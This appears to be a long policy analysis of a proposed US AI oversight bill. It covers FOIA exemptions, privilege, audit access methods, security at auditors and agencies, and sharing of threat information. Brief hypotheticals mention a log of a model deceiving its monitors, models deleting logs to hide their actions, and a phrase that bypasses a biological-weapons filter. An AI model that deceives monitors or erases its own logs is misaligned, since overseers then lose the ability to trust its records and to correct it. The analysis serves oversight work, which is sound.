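
The U.S. Attorney General would enforce the duty to file incident reports but has no express right to see them, even though states could receive them by opting in. The rule limiting these reports to staff with a need to know could cover Justice Department lawyers, but the bill should name those lawyers explicitly.

### Would the FOIA exemption hold?

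A federal agency must release a requested record unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify withholding the record. The judge decides the matter afresh and can read the record in private.

Section 5 of the July bill exempts from FOIA "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary" under that section, but the clause has a drafting flaw. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. Under a 2009 amendment, a statute enacted later qualifies only if it specifically cites the paragraph containing Exemption 3, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). The July bill cites only section 552, so read literally, it does not qualify.

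The government would reply that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one words its laws, and that the clause is plainly meant to block FOIA requests. Federal appeals courts have split on this question in cases about a 2012 law that restricted the release of gun-tracing data and also lacked the citation. The Second Circuit accepted the restriction as an exemption in *Everytown v. ATF* (2020), while the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2020). The FRONTIER Act's clause would have a better chance than many because it refers to FOIA by section number, but adding "(b)(3)" would remove the doubt.

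The clause also covers only information disclosed to the Under Secretary. The Attorney General could obtain the same IVO report on request, and an IVO would send the Secretary of Commerce its referrals about imminent danger. A requester might therefore ask the Justice Department for a report that the Under Secretary's office could refuse to release.

Section 4 contains no FOIA exemption, so it doesn't exempt incident reports, summaries of internal use, or the unredacted copies that developers would send to the Under Secretary. The need-to-know rule probably wouldn't count as an exemption, since it doesn't mention FOIA. As a result, a developer's account of how a thief copied its model weights would have weaker protection than an IVO's summary of the same theft.

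### The fallback for incident reports

To withhold an incident report, the agency would mostly rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from others. Most disputes have been about what "confidential" means.

In 1974, the federal appeals court in Washington adopted a test that treated information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The court relaxed this test for voluntary submissions in *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), which concerned an anti-nuclear group's request for safety reports that a nuclear industry body had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It held that voluntary submissions are confidential if the provider would not customarily make them public. The court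 kept the 1974 test for information that the government compels, which would include a developer's incident reports.

The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Since the decision, it has mattered much less whether a company was required to supply the information.

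An incident report would probably pass this test. Developers usually keep the details of a security breach private, and the bill would give them a channel for reporting "confidentially". A developer that described the theft on its blog would lose protection for the facts it published.

It is less certain that every incident report is "commercial". The Washington appeals court ruled in 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information does not become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. The design of a developer's security system is probably commercial. A log of a model deceiving its monitors is harder to classify, though the developer could call it a record of how its product performs. The same court accepted in 1983 that manufacturers' safety data on lens implants were commercial.

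The agency would also have to release any part of the report that it could reasonably separate from the confidential material. A requester might get the date of a theft and perhaps the developer's name, but not the thief's method. Under a 1987 executive order, the agency generally has to notify the company before releasing material that may be confidential. The company can sue to stop the release.

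But Exemption 4 protects business secrets, and an agency cannot withhold a record solely because releasing it would endanger the public. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy wanted to withhold maps showing how far explosions at a weapons depot might reach. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters, and left it to Congress to fill any gap. If a member of the public reported a way around a biological-weapons filter, the agency might struggle to show that the method was the developer's confidential commercial information. The agency might be able to withhold the method by classifying it or by using the exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life, but each option has its own conditions.

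Congress has already written a better confidentiality clause for a similar channel. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It exempts their reports from FOIA, with the correct citation, and from state and local records laws. Under the act, filing a report doesn't waive any legal privilege. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could adapt these protections for section 4.

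### What happens to an official who leaks?

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information that they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The maximum sentence is a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and anyone convicted must lose their job. The act covers a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the act covers at least as much information as FOIA's Exemption 4. FOIA exemptions normally let an agency choose whether to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to withhold most information under Exemption 4.

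The act is a fairly weak deterrent. An official who leaked the annex on the failed filter would face at most a fifth of the maximum prison term for leaking a tax return, and prosecutions are rare. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their records. The July bill adds no penalty for leaks.

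The act also doesn't apply to state officials or, in general, to people who work for an IVO or a compliance auditor. Confidentiality agreements and ordinary trade secret law would bind the auditors. Stealing a trade secret is punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner, so an auditor who lost an annex by accident would not have committed this crime.

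Since 2016, individuals have been immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A compliance auditor who found an unreported theft of model weights could use that protection. The developer might still sue the auditor for breaching the confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could not be sure of winning. The bill could make such agreements unenforceable against reports to the Under Secretary.

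### Would sharing a document expose it in a lawsuit?

A FOIA exemption does not keep a document out of a lawsuit. If the model with the failed filter contributed to a disaster, victims who sued the developer could demand the IVO report. Federal courts have mostly declined to recognise a privilege that would let a company withhold candid reviews of its own safety. The judge would probably restrict who could read the annex, but the victims' lawyers would learn that the developer had done nothing for six months.

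Existing law protects some of the material around such a report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a lawyer's memo on whether a theft was reportable might be privileged, but the time of the theft would not be.

Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Dow Chemical had kept this protection after showing a document to its financial auditor, because the auditor was neither a potential adversary nor likely to pass the document to one. An IVO, however, must report its findings to a government that can sue the developer, so a court might well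 treat showing a document to the IVO as a step towards showing it to an adversary.

Nearly all federal appeals courts that have considered the question have rejected "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The main exception is the Eighth Circuit, which accepted it in 1978. A company usually does not waive privilege when the law compels it to disclose a document, but the July bill probably does not compel disclosure of privileged documents. The bill gives auditors access to all "information reasonably necessary" for their work without mentioning privilege, and courts are reluctant to read general words as abolishing privilege.

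A developer would therefore have good reason to withhold its lawyers' memo. An IVO would have to disclose that refusal in its report, but a compliance auditor would not.

Developers would also have a reason to run safety investigations through their lawyers, as many companies already do after data breaches. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting findings and recommendations in writing, for fear that plaintiffs would obtain them. Without written findings, a company's own engineers have a harder time learning from the breach.

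The act could state that companies do not waive privilege when they disclose documents to an auditor or agency under it, which would remove one reason for withholding them. Congress has given banks that protection when they share documents with their supervisors. Victims who sue would lose little, because they could not have obtained the privileged documents anyway.

Barring IVO reports themselves from use in lawsuits would be much harder to justify. The IVO would already be immune from almost all claims, and its report might be the victims' only independent account of what the developer knew.

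### What would happen to the states' copies?

State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports, summaries of internal use and IVO reports, though the bill is unclear about how much of the IVO reports they would see. They would probably get the redacted version of a regular report, since the bill lets only the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General request the full text.

The bill does not provide for a redacted version of the supplemental reports that IVOs write when an earlier finding no longer holds. States would presumably receive these reports in full, although they may be more sensitive than the regular reports.

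FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so section 5's exemption would not cover a state's copy of the information. State public records laws would apply to it instead, since the July bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place. Most of these laws protect trade secrets and investigative files to some degree, and many exempt records that federal law makes confidential. But they vary, and a requester could request the records from the state with the weakest protection.

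In Florida, for example, only the legislature can create an exemption, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, so an attorney general's promise of confidentiality would not exempt a report. California's SB-53 exempts incident reports filed with the Office of Emergency Services, but a copy of a federal report in the California attorney general's files would need a different exemption, perhaps the one for the attorney general's investigations.

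The Under Secretary may make rules for opting in and for "secure transmission" to the states. Those rules could require a state to show that its law would protect the reports. But a rule about transmission might not be able to override a state's records law, so Congress should settle the question in the statute, as it did for cyber incident reports.

Excluding the states would be simpler, but then no one else could enforce the law if the Justice Department declined to sue. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, which may increase the number of state attorneys general willing to sue when a Republican administration is not.

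These gaps could matter more under Trahan's revision. Lau and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast describe its wider reporting duties and its federal minimum for state law, but neither mentions new confidentiality rules. If the additional reports came under the current section 4, they would have no specific FOIA exemption. Stricter state laws would also remain in force, so states would collect reports under those laws as well as copies of the federal ones.

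### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

Broad secrecy can hide failures that the public has good reason to know about. Section 5's exemption covers an entire IVO report, including the passage on the developer's six months of inaction. If the developer wrongly blacked out that passage, ordinary FOIA rules would let a journalist ask a judge to release it. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would decide, and only officials could request a review.

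The argument for secrecy is that companies write less down when they expect outsiders to read it. The research on data breaches supports this, but the lawyers in that study were worried mainly about lawsuits. Section 5's exemption would not protect companies from lawsuits or stop an attorney general from using an IVO report against the developer. It might reassure a company that fears bad publicity or competitors, but the public would lose a good deal of information for what may be a small gain in candour.

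A better law would protect dangerous details more strongly and findings about conduct less. Methods of bypassing a filter and descriptions of how a company guards its weights should be exempt from disclosure by any federal or state office that holds them, whether or not they count as commercial. The exemption for the rest of an IVO report could then cover only passages that the developer was entitled to redact, and a judge would decide disputes. Developers would also get the clause preserving privilege, which probably affects what they write down more than the exemption does.

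Judges could make mistakes under such a rule. A failure rate that looks harmless might help an attacker who already knew which filter the developer used, and few judges could recognise that without expert advice. In national security cases, judges usually defer to an agency's explanation of why a detail is dangerous, and they would probably do the same here. But an agency would find it much harder to argue that the developer's delay in fixing the filter is a security secret.

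## How can secret material be inspected without leaking?

Confidentiality laws can deter and punish leaks, but they cannot make leaked information secret again. Developers are better protected if outsiders can examine material without taking a copy. Some material needs much more care than the rest, so the choice of method depends on how much harm a leak would do.

### What would a leak cost?

The table ranks five kinds of material by how much harm a leak would do, from most to least. The order is a matter of judgement. Dangerous-capability results come from tests of whether a model can help with something like a biological weapon.

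| Material | What a leak could do | How to inspect it | What could leave the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Give a thief the whole model for good | Run tests on the developer's own machines | Test results |
| Details of safeguards and their weaknesses | Help attackers until the developer fixes the weakness | Read on site, test under supervision | Failure rate, severity, whether a fix exists |
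| Dangerous-capability results | Spread the model's dangerous answers; the scores reveal much less | A few specialists read the answers on site | Scores and a general account of the method |
| Internal governance records | Embarrass the company or help competitors | Read on site, with notes allowed | Dates and quotations that support a finding |
| Summaries | Do little harm, if the author left out the details | Send by encrypted transfer | The whole document |

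The most harmful material can be harder to leak than the rest. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take almost two days, so a developer that monitors its network has time to notice. A description of a weakness in a filter might fit in one sentence, which an auditor could memorize. Limits on copying therefore protect model weights but do little to keep a weakness secret, so a developer should show it to few people and fix it quickly.

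The sensitivity of information can also change. Details of a weakness are of little use to an attacker once the developer has fixed it, but a developer can't take back stolen weights. Summaries become more sensitive when they are kept together, because a full set from every developer would show a spy which company has the worst security.

### Reading on the developer's premises

The simplest way to inspect documents is in a reading room. The developer puts its records on a computer with no network connection, auditors leave their phones outside, and a log records who opened each file. American courts use a similar method in patent cases, when one company's experts need to study a competitor's source code. The federal court for Northern California has a model order that lets the experts search the code on a secured computer. They can't copy it, but they can request paper copies of the limited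 portions they need for court filings.

Brundage and colleagues propose that developers share some information with only part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

Reading on site lets an auditor establish what a company knew and decided. In the case of the biological-weapons filter that failed in 30 of 100 attempts, internal emails could show who learned of the weakness in September and who postponed the fix. Reading on site prevents bulk copying, but auditors can still remember what they read. Any developer could offer this kind of access now. However, an auditor can read only the records the developer has put on the computer, and may not know what is missing.

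Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. An AI system could search 50,000 staff messages for mentions of the filter and list the dates, without showing the auditor the other messages. If the developer's model did the search, though, the auditor would be relying on the product under audit. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the model, run it on the developer's computers and check a random sample of the originals.

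### Testing a model without taking it away

Auditors rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can work with the model on the developer's machines while its security staff watch. With this supervised access, an auditor can switch off the filters, train the model further to see whether it has hidden abilities, and examine its internal workings. The auditor can also check whether customers' requests actually pass through the filter the developer describes.

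This is probably the best way to find out why a model got a low score on a dangerous test. It is technically possible today, but it takes time from the developer's engineers. It also shows the auditor's questions to the developer, who could train its model on them to get a better result next time.

Remote queries are cheaper than on-site inspection. The auditor sends questions from its own office through an interface like the one paying customers use, and receives only the answers. It can run thousands of questions overnight and repeat them after every update. Brundage and colleagues want such continuous automated monitoring because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system.

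Remote access is the most mature technical method because developers already sell it. It keeps the weights inside the company, but auditors see only a system's responses. They cannot be sure that these come from the model they are auditing, whether that is the one customers use or an unreleased one that employees use. Answers to dangerous questions are also stored on the auditors' computers, which then need protection.

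### Releasing only the result

Some institutions let outsiders analyse confidential data without taking it away. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, allows approved researchers to work with confidential records in secure facilities, and its staff review the results before the researchers can remove them. A developer could do the same for AI tests. The auditor would write a test program, the developer's security staff would check that it couldn't leak secret material, and the auditor would receive only the scores.

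A newer version, confidential computing, relies on special processors. These encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it, and produce a signed record of which program ran. A test would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions.
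3. Each side checks the signed record to confirm that the agreed program is running, then releases its decryption key to the processor.
4. The processor runs the test and outputs the score.

The auditor never sees the weights. Because the developer never sees the auditor's questions, the auditor can reuse them. This would provide some of the protection against gaming that Brundage and colleagues say audit criteria need.

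Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature for several years, but running a frontier model this way means securing many chips and the connections between them. Academic researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in such hardware, especially when an attacker has physical control of the machine, as the developer usually would in an audit. The method is ready for trials, but an auditor who suspects deception shouldn't rely on it alone.

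Releasing only the score also limits what the auditor can learn. A score of 30 failures in 100 doesn't show whether the failures had one cause or ten. That makes the method better for repeating a well-understood test than for investigating something new.

### Checking claims with cryptography and hardware

Hashing is a cryptographic tool that engineers use every day and that takes little computing power. It turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one number in a model's weights produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. If an auditor recorded the hash of the model it tested in March, it could check in September whether the developer was still using exactly the same weights. The auditor would still have to watch the new hash being computed, or find another way to verify that it came from the weights actually in use.

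Zero-knowledge proofs could close that gap by letting a developer prove a statement about a secret file without revealing it, for example that the model with a particular hash produced a particular answer. These proofs take a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system published by Haochen Sun and colleagues in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Later systems are faster, but frontier models are much larger and an audit may need thousands of answers.

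Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of the computing they do. An auditor could use those records to check whether a developer had declared every large training run, which none of the other methods can establish. The idea is still mostly at the research stage. For now, an auditor could compare the declared runs with the company's electricity use and chip purchases, a cruder check that might still expose a large undeclared run.

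Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research and early trials of methods that could support their two highest levels of assurance.

### Why the evidence can stay behind

Most people who act on an audit need its findings but not the underlying evidence. The Under Secretary needs to know how often the filter failed and that the developer had left it unfixed after an earlier warning, but doesn't need the text of the attempts to decide what to do. An official who doubts the finding can send a specialist to the developer to inspect the evidence.

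Someone has to preserve the evidence behind an audit. Auditors normally keep working papers, which are the notes, samples and calculations that connect what they saw with what they concluded. Without them, critical findings are hard to defend, a regulator cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, and a new auditor cannot check whether last year's problem has returned. The developer also cannot show that a favourable audit was thorough.

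A sealed file would solve most of this. At the end of the audit, the auditor would put its working papers in an encrypted file on the developer's premises and take away only the file's hash. The developer and the auditor would each hold part of the key, so neither could open the file alone, but the Under Secretary could order both to open it. If the developer altered the file, it would no longer match the auditor's hash. The developer could still destroy the file, but the loss would be obvious, and Congress could make destroying it an offence.

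The auditor should still be able to take home notes that contain no dangerous details. An auditor defending a finding a year later may need a line such as "interviewed the head of testing on 4 March about the September warning", which is useless to an attacker.

### The bill's two standards

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, restrictions on a compliance audit don't have to match the sensitivity of the material, so a developer could ban notes on board minutes as well as on an unfiltered model's answers. But restrictions on an IVO must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer could probably stop an IVO from copying the annex on the failed filter, but would struggle to justify a ban on writing down who attended a meeting.

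The IVO standard is better, but its grounds are too narrow. The compliance clause also lets a developer protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and the IVO clause mentions none of these. This would seldom matter, because most dangerous material in a developer's files is also confidential business information. But if an outside scientist warned the developer that its model had produced a dangerous recipe, the recipe might be hazardous without being the developer's secret. Congress could add the missing grounds to the IVO clause and apply "narrowly tailored" to both kinds of audit.

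Disputes over access could also take a long time to resolve, because the bill's procedure for disputed redactions doesn't cover security rules. An IVO could refer the developer to the Attorney General, who would have to sue. Many IVOs would accept the restriction instead, because they have a deadline to meet and want to keep the client. A quick ruling from the Under Secretary would give them a better option.

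The standards also have opposite effects on working papers, since a compliance auditor might leave with nothing while an IVO must keep each unredacted report and its supporting material for five years. An IVO that wrote two reports a year for each of two clients would hold 20 reports and their evidence after five years. A developer might argue that its security rules forbid the IVO from keeping the evidence, and the bill doesn't say whether those rules or the retention duty would prevail. Allowing IVOs to meet the duty by keeping sealed files at the developer would resolve the conflict and leave less material at the IVO to steal.

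Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues mention new security rules for auditors in Trahan's revision.

### Who would check the auditors' own security?

The July bill sets no security standard for an IVO's computers. A ten-person non-profit could receive a licence and then store descriptions of weaknesses that several of the world's most valuable companies have not fixed. Foreign intelligence services might find the non-profit an easier target than any of its clients.

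The Under Secretary could close this gap by regulation, since the bill allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. Subcontractors would have to meet the same standard, because the bill holds them to every duty of the IVO that hired them.

Security rules in other industries offer a starting point. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that these systems work less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable lead body, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The strictest of its models for AI developers includes standards for defending against state-backed attackers, in-person inspections, and tests in which government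 specialists try to break in.

The study is about developers, but an IVO that holds a developer's secrets has to keep out the same thieves. A licence could require an IVO to pass a break-in test before receiving any sensitive material and every year afterwards. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity. An IVO that reads everything on site and takes away only harmless notes would need much less protection than one that stores test logs. This would give small IVOs a reason to leave the evidence with the developer.

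They also suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programmes. IVOs could benefit from the same access when vetting their own staff, because people can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, obtained its regulator's confidential inspection plans through people it had hired from the regulator.

### What happened when the government lost companies' secrets

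Two recent breaches show that the security of sensitive files depends heavily on where an agency keeps them. The more serious one was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC (2025) reported that on 11 February 2025 it discovered unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes, and that it confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised. According to The Paypers' *Hackers infiltrated 100 US bank regulators' emails for more than a year*, a Microsoft security team had alerted the agency.

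Fortune (2025) reported, from a draft letter to Congress, that the intruders had access to roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 until the agency removed them about 21 months later. Their targets included senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. PYMNTS's *OCC Notifies Congress of ‘Major Security Incident’ Involving Email Access*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the breach affected about 100 employees.

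In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC referred to a "limited number" of accounts and said there was no sign of an impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the incident was major. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* reported that the emails contained "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of federally regulated institutions. In a letter of 14 April, two months after the discovery, the agency said it was still working out how much data the intruders had compromised, according to Orrick's *OCC provides an update on its security breach given institutional risk* (2025). The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, promised accountability for the weaknesses and for "any missed internal findings", which suggests that the agency may have overlooked earlier warnings.

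Bloomberg reported that month that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had responded by sharing less information with the OCC electronically. A bank can't lawfully hide its books from its examiners, so the examiners probably did more of their reading on the banks' premises. An AI developer whose reports leaked would have the same incentive to put less in writing, and the July bill's loose rules on internal-use summaries would make that easier.

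The other breach was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the government on computer security. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held surveys of hazardous chemicals at industrial sites, the sites' vulnerability assessments and security plans, and personal details of people the government had screened against terrorist lists. CISA said in June 2024 that an intruder had got into a remote-access device connected to the system between 23 and 26 January. It found no evidence that the intruder had reached the files or taken any data, but treated the breach as a major incident because the personal details of more than 100,000 people might have been at risk. It notified the companies and advised account holders to change any password they had also used elsewhere.

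The chemical files were at least as dangerous as the bank emails, but they seem to have been kept much safer. CISA had encrypted them and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, and it detected the intrusion within days. The OCC's secrets were in ordinary mailboxes that one administrative account could open. But CISA may have put the companies' files at risk needlessly by keeping them, because Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in.

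### What should the Under Secretary hold?

The July bill requires the Under Secretary to protect incident reports and internal-use summaries from unauthorised access, and to set up a secure way to submit IVO reports and other sensitive information. These duties would be easier to meet if the Under Secretary's office kept less of this material. It could receive an IVO's findings in full but read the most dangerous annexes at the developer's offices, and delete the details of a weakness some months after the developer had fixed it. State attorneys general could read reports through a federal system that logs each visit, instead of receiving copies. Some of this would require amending the bill, which now has the IVO send the Under Secretary the whole report.

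If only the developer stores the annexes, officials might be unable to get a document during an emergency because the developer's systems are down or its managers refuse to cooperate. Keeping a second encrypted copy with an independent custodian would guard against that, but it would add another location to secure.

The bill also doesn't say what the Under Secretary would have to do after a breach of the office's own files. Federal law requires agencies to tell Congress about major security incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for warning developers whose reports were stolen. If someone stole the annex on the failed filter, the filter's developer would need to know within hours so it could change the filter before anyone used the information in the annex.

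## What would government send back to auditors and companies?

Warning developers after a breach is one case in which the government would have to share information. The July bill deals almost entirely with information that developers and IVOs send to the government. In return they get mostly rules, requests for more information and, in the worst case, an emergency order. But the government could supply three things that companies and auditors can't produce themselves: intelligence about who is trying to attack them, patterns that appear only when incidents at several developers are compared, and the criteria officials use to judge a model.

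### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| Activity | How it works | What the July bill has |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Voluntary, continuing and mutual, usually before anything goes wrong | No mutual channel |
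| Incident reporting | Usually required and one-way, after a defined event | Reports to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| Incident response | Urgent work to contain an incident, led by the developer | Notice to law enforcement when lives are at risk; emergency orders |

The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to regulatory duties. The July bill comes close to creating this problem. A large developer could send a confidential report on a catastrophic risk through the Under Secretary's channel, in addition to the summaries it must file. But state attorneys general who opt in would also receive that report, and they can sue. A company that only wanted advice on a strange test result would therefore have good reason not to report it.

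The Forum also argues that reporting near misses should be voluntary, because a broad duty to report them would produce so many reports that serious cases would be hard to spot. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow duties, but the point about volume is sound. However, the July bill exempts most near misses from mandatory reporting without giving companies a protected way to share them.

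### What do the Forum's members tell each other?

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. The agreement covers only information about a weakness in a model or its safeguards, a threat such as an attempt to steal weights, or a capability that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for the safety and security purposes the agreement lists. If one company shares a phrase that gets past its biological-weapons filter, another can train its own filter to catch the phrase but can't mention the weakness in a sales pitch.

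Outsiders can verify very little of this. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no figures and describes no particular fix. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, or whether one company supplied most of them. A yearly count of warnings, with the time members took to act on them, would fill some of these gaps without revealing any weakness.

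Under the July bill, an IVO could check one developer's part in the exchange by asking to see the warnings the developer received and how it responded. The Forum's list of permitted uses doesn't clearly cover showing a warning to an auditor, but a developer could hardly rely on a private agreement to refuse access that a statute requires.

The Forum says it wants to add other AI companies and explore sharing information with government. For now, the pilot's members depend on each other for warnings, and none of them can intercept a foreign spy agency's messages.

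### Warnings about attackers

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns that a foreign government has bribed a technician at a data centre where two developers train their models. Neither developer is likely to discover this alone. The agency could brief the developers' employees who hold security clearances. It could also remove anything that reveals its source and send an unclassified warning, which might tell the developers only to check who has physical access to certain machines.

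The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't require anyone to send such warnings, and its need-to-know rule for incident reports might discourage them. If one developer reported that thieves had got in through a flaw in widely used software, other developers' security teams would need to know the same day. But the rule allows only "personnel" to see the reports, which probably means government staff. The Under Secretary could probably describe the flaw without passing on the report, but a cautious official might still wait for a lawyer's opinion, giving the thieves time to try another company. Adding a sentence that authorises warnings to developers and IVOs would remove the doubt.

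The Under Secretary would also need people to write the warnings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. That office would have 180 days to write several sets of rules and open two reporting channels, so it would probably neglect the warnings, which the bill doesn't assign to it. For ordinary software flaws, it could rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already publishes a list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. That agency has less experience with attacks on the models themselves.

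### Patterns across companies

Suppose three developers each report within two months that one of their models deleted logs to hide what it had done. Each developer might treat this as a quirk of its own training. The Under Secretary, with all three reports, could compare the models and find that the developers had bought training exercises from the same contractor. An IVO with two of these developers as clients might notice the similarity, but its confidentiality agreements would probably stop it from telling either one about the other.

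Under the July bill, pooled incident data would appear only in the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the President. That report would come too late and be too general to help a developer about to use the same exercises. Aviation regulators return pooled safety data to airlines, but there are many more airlines than frontier developers, so developers could often guess which of them had reported an incident. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by describing the exercises and the behaviour they seemed to cause, without saying how many companies had reported it or when.

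Accounts of Trahan's November revision describe wider reporting duties, but they mention no new flow of warnings or pooled data back to developers.

### A working model from cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports this kind of two-way exchange. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can send a technical description to other banks or to the Department of Homeland Security, which can pass it on. Before sharing, the bank must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The act also requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing what they know, including classified warnings for people with clearances.

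Participation is voluntary, so the act relies on legal protection to encourage it. Summaries by two law firms, Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), describe the main protections:

- Companies are immune from lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing threat information as the act allows.
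- Competitors can exchange this information without violating antitrust law.
- Federal and state agencies can't release it under FOIA or state records laws.
- A company that shares a document doesn't give up legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal agencies can use the information mainly for cybersecurity.

The act also bars regulators from using shared information in enforcement actions against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable limit. If Congress added one, it should cover only information that companies share voluntarily. Otherwise, a developer could tell the government about a theft it is required to report, then claim that regulators could not use that information against it.

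The 2015 Act already covers some of what AI developers need to share. An attempt to steal model weights is an attack on a computer system, so the Act covers a description of it. The Act probably doesn't cover a phrase that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, because the user hasn't broken into anything. It doesn't cover a test result showing that a model can design a toxin.

Wiley Rein credits the act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks. Officials and companies contained the intruders in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. It is hard to know how much of that cooperation would have happened without the act.

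### Why the act keeps expiring

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. In September a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date from the end of that month to 11 December.

The autumn lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the protections, and they might share less if the protections expired permanently. A permanent expiry could also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which agencies and operators of critical infrastructure find and patch software flaws. Industry groups quoted in Federal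 News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the act.

In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire within days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had voted to extend it through 2035 in section 1706 of its annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations had asked negotiators to keep that section in the final version. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul (R-Kentucky), who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants a renewal to address his concerns about free speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

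The June draft of the AI bill would have renewed the act too, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The sponsors left the renewal out of the July bill, so developers' protection when they share threat information depends on other legislation.

### When competitors compare notes

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about a way around a filter seldom does that. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement by several developers to delay their next models is much riskier, because customers would have fewer products to choose from. Customers who proved an antitrust violation could recover three times their losses.

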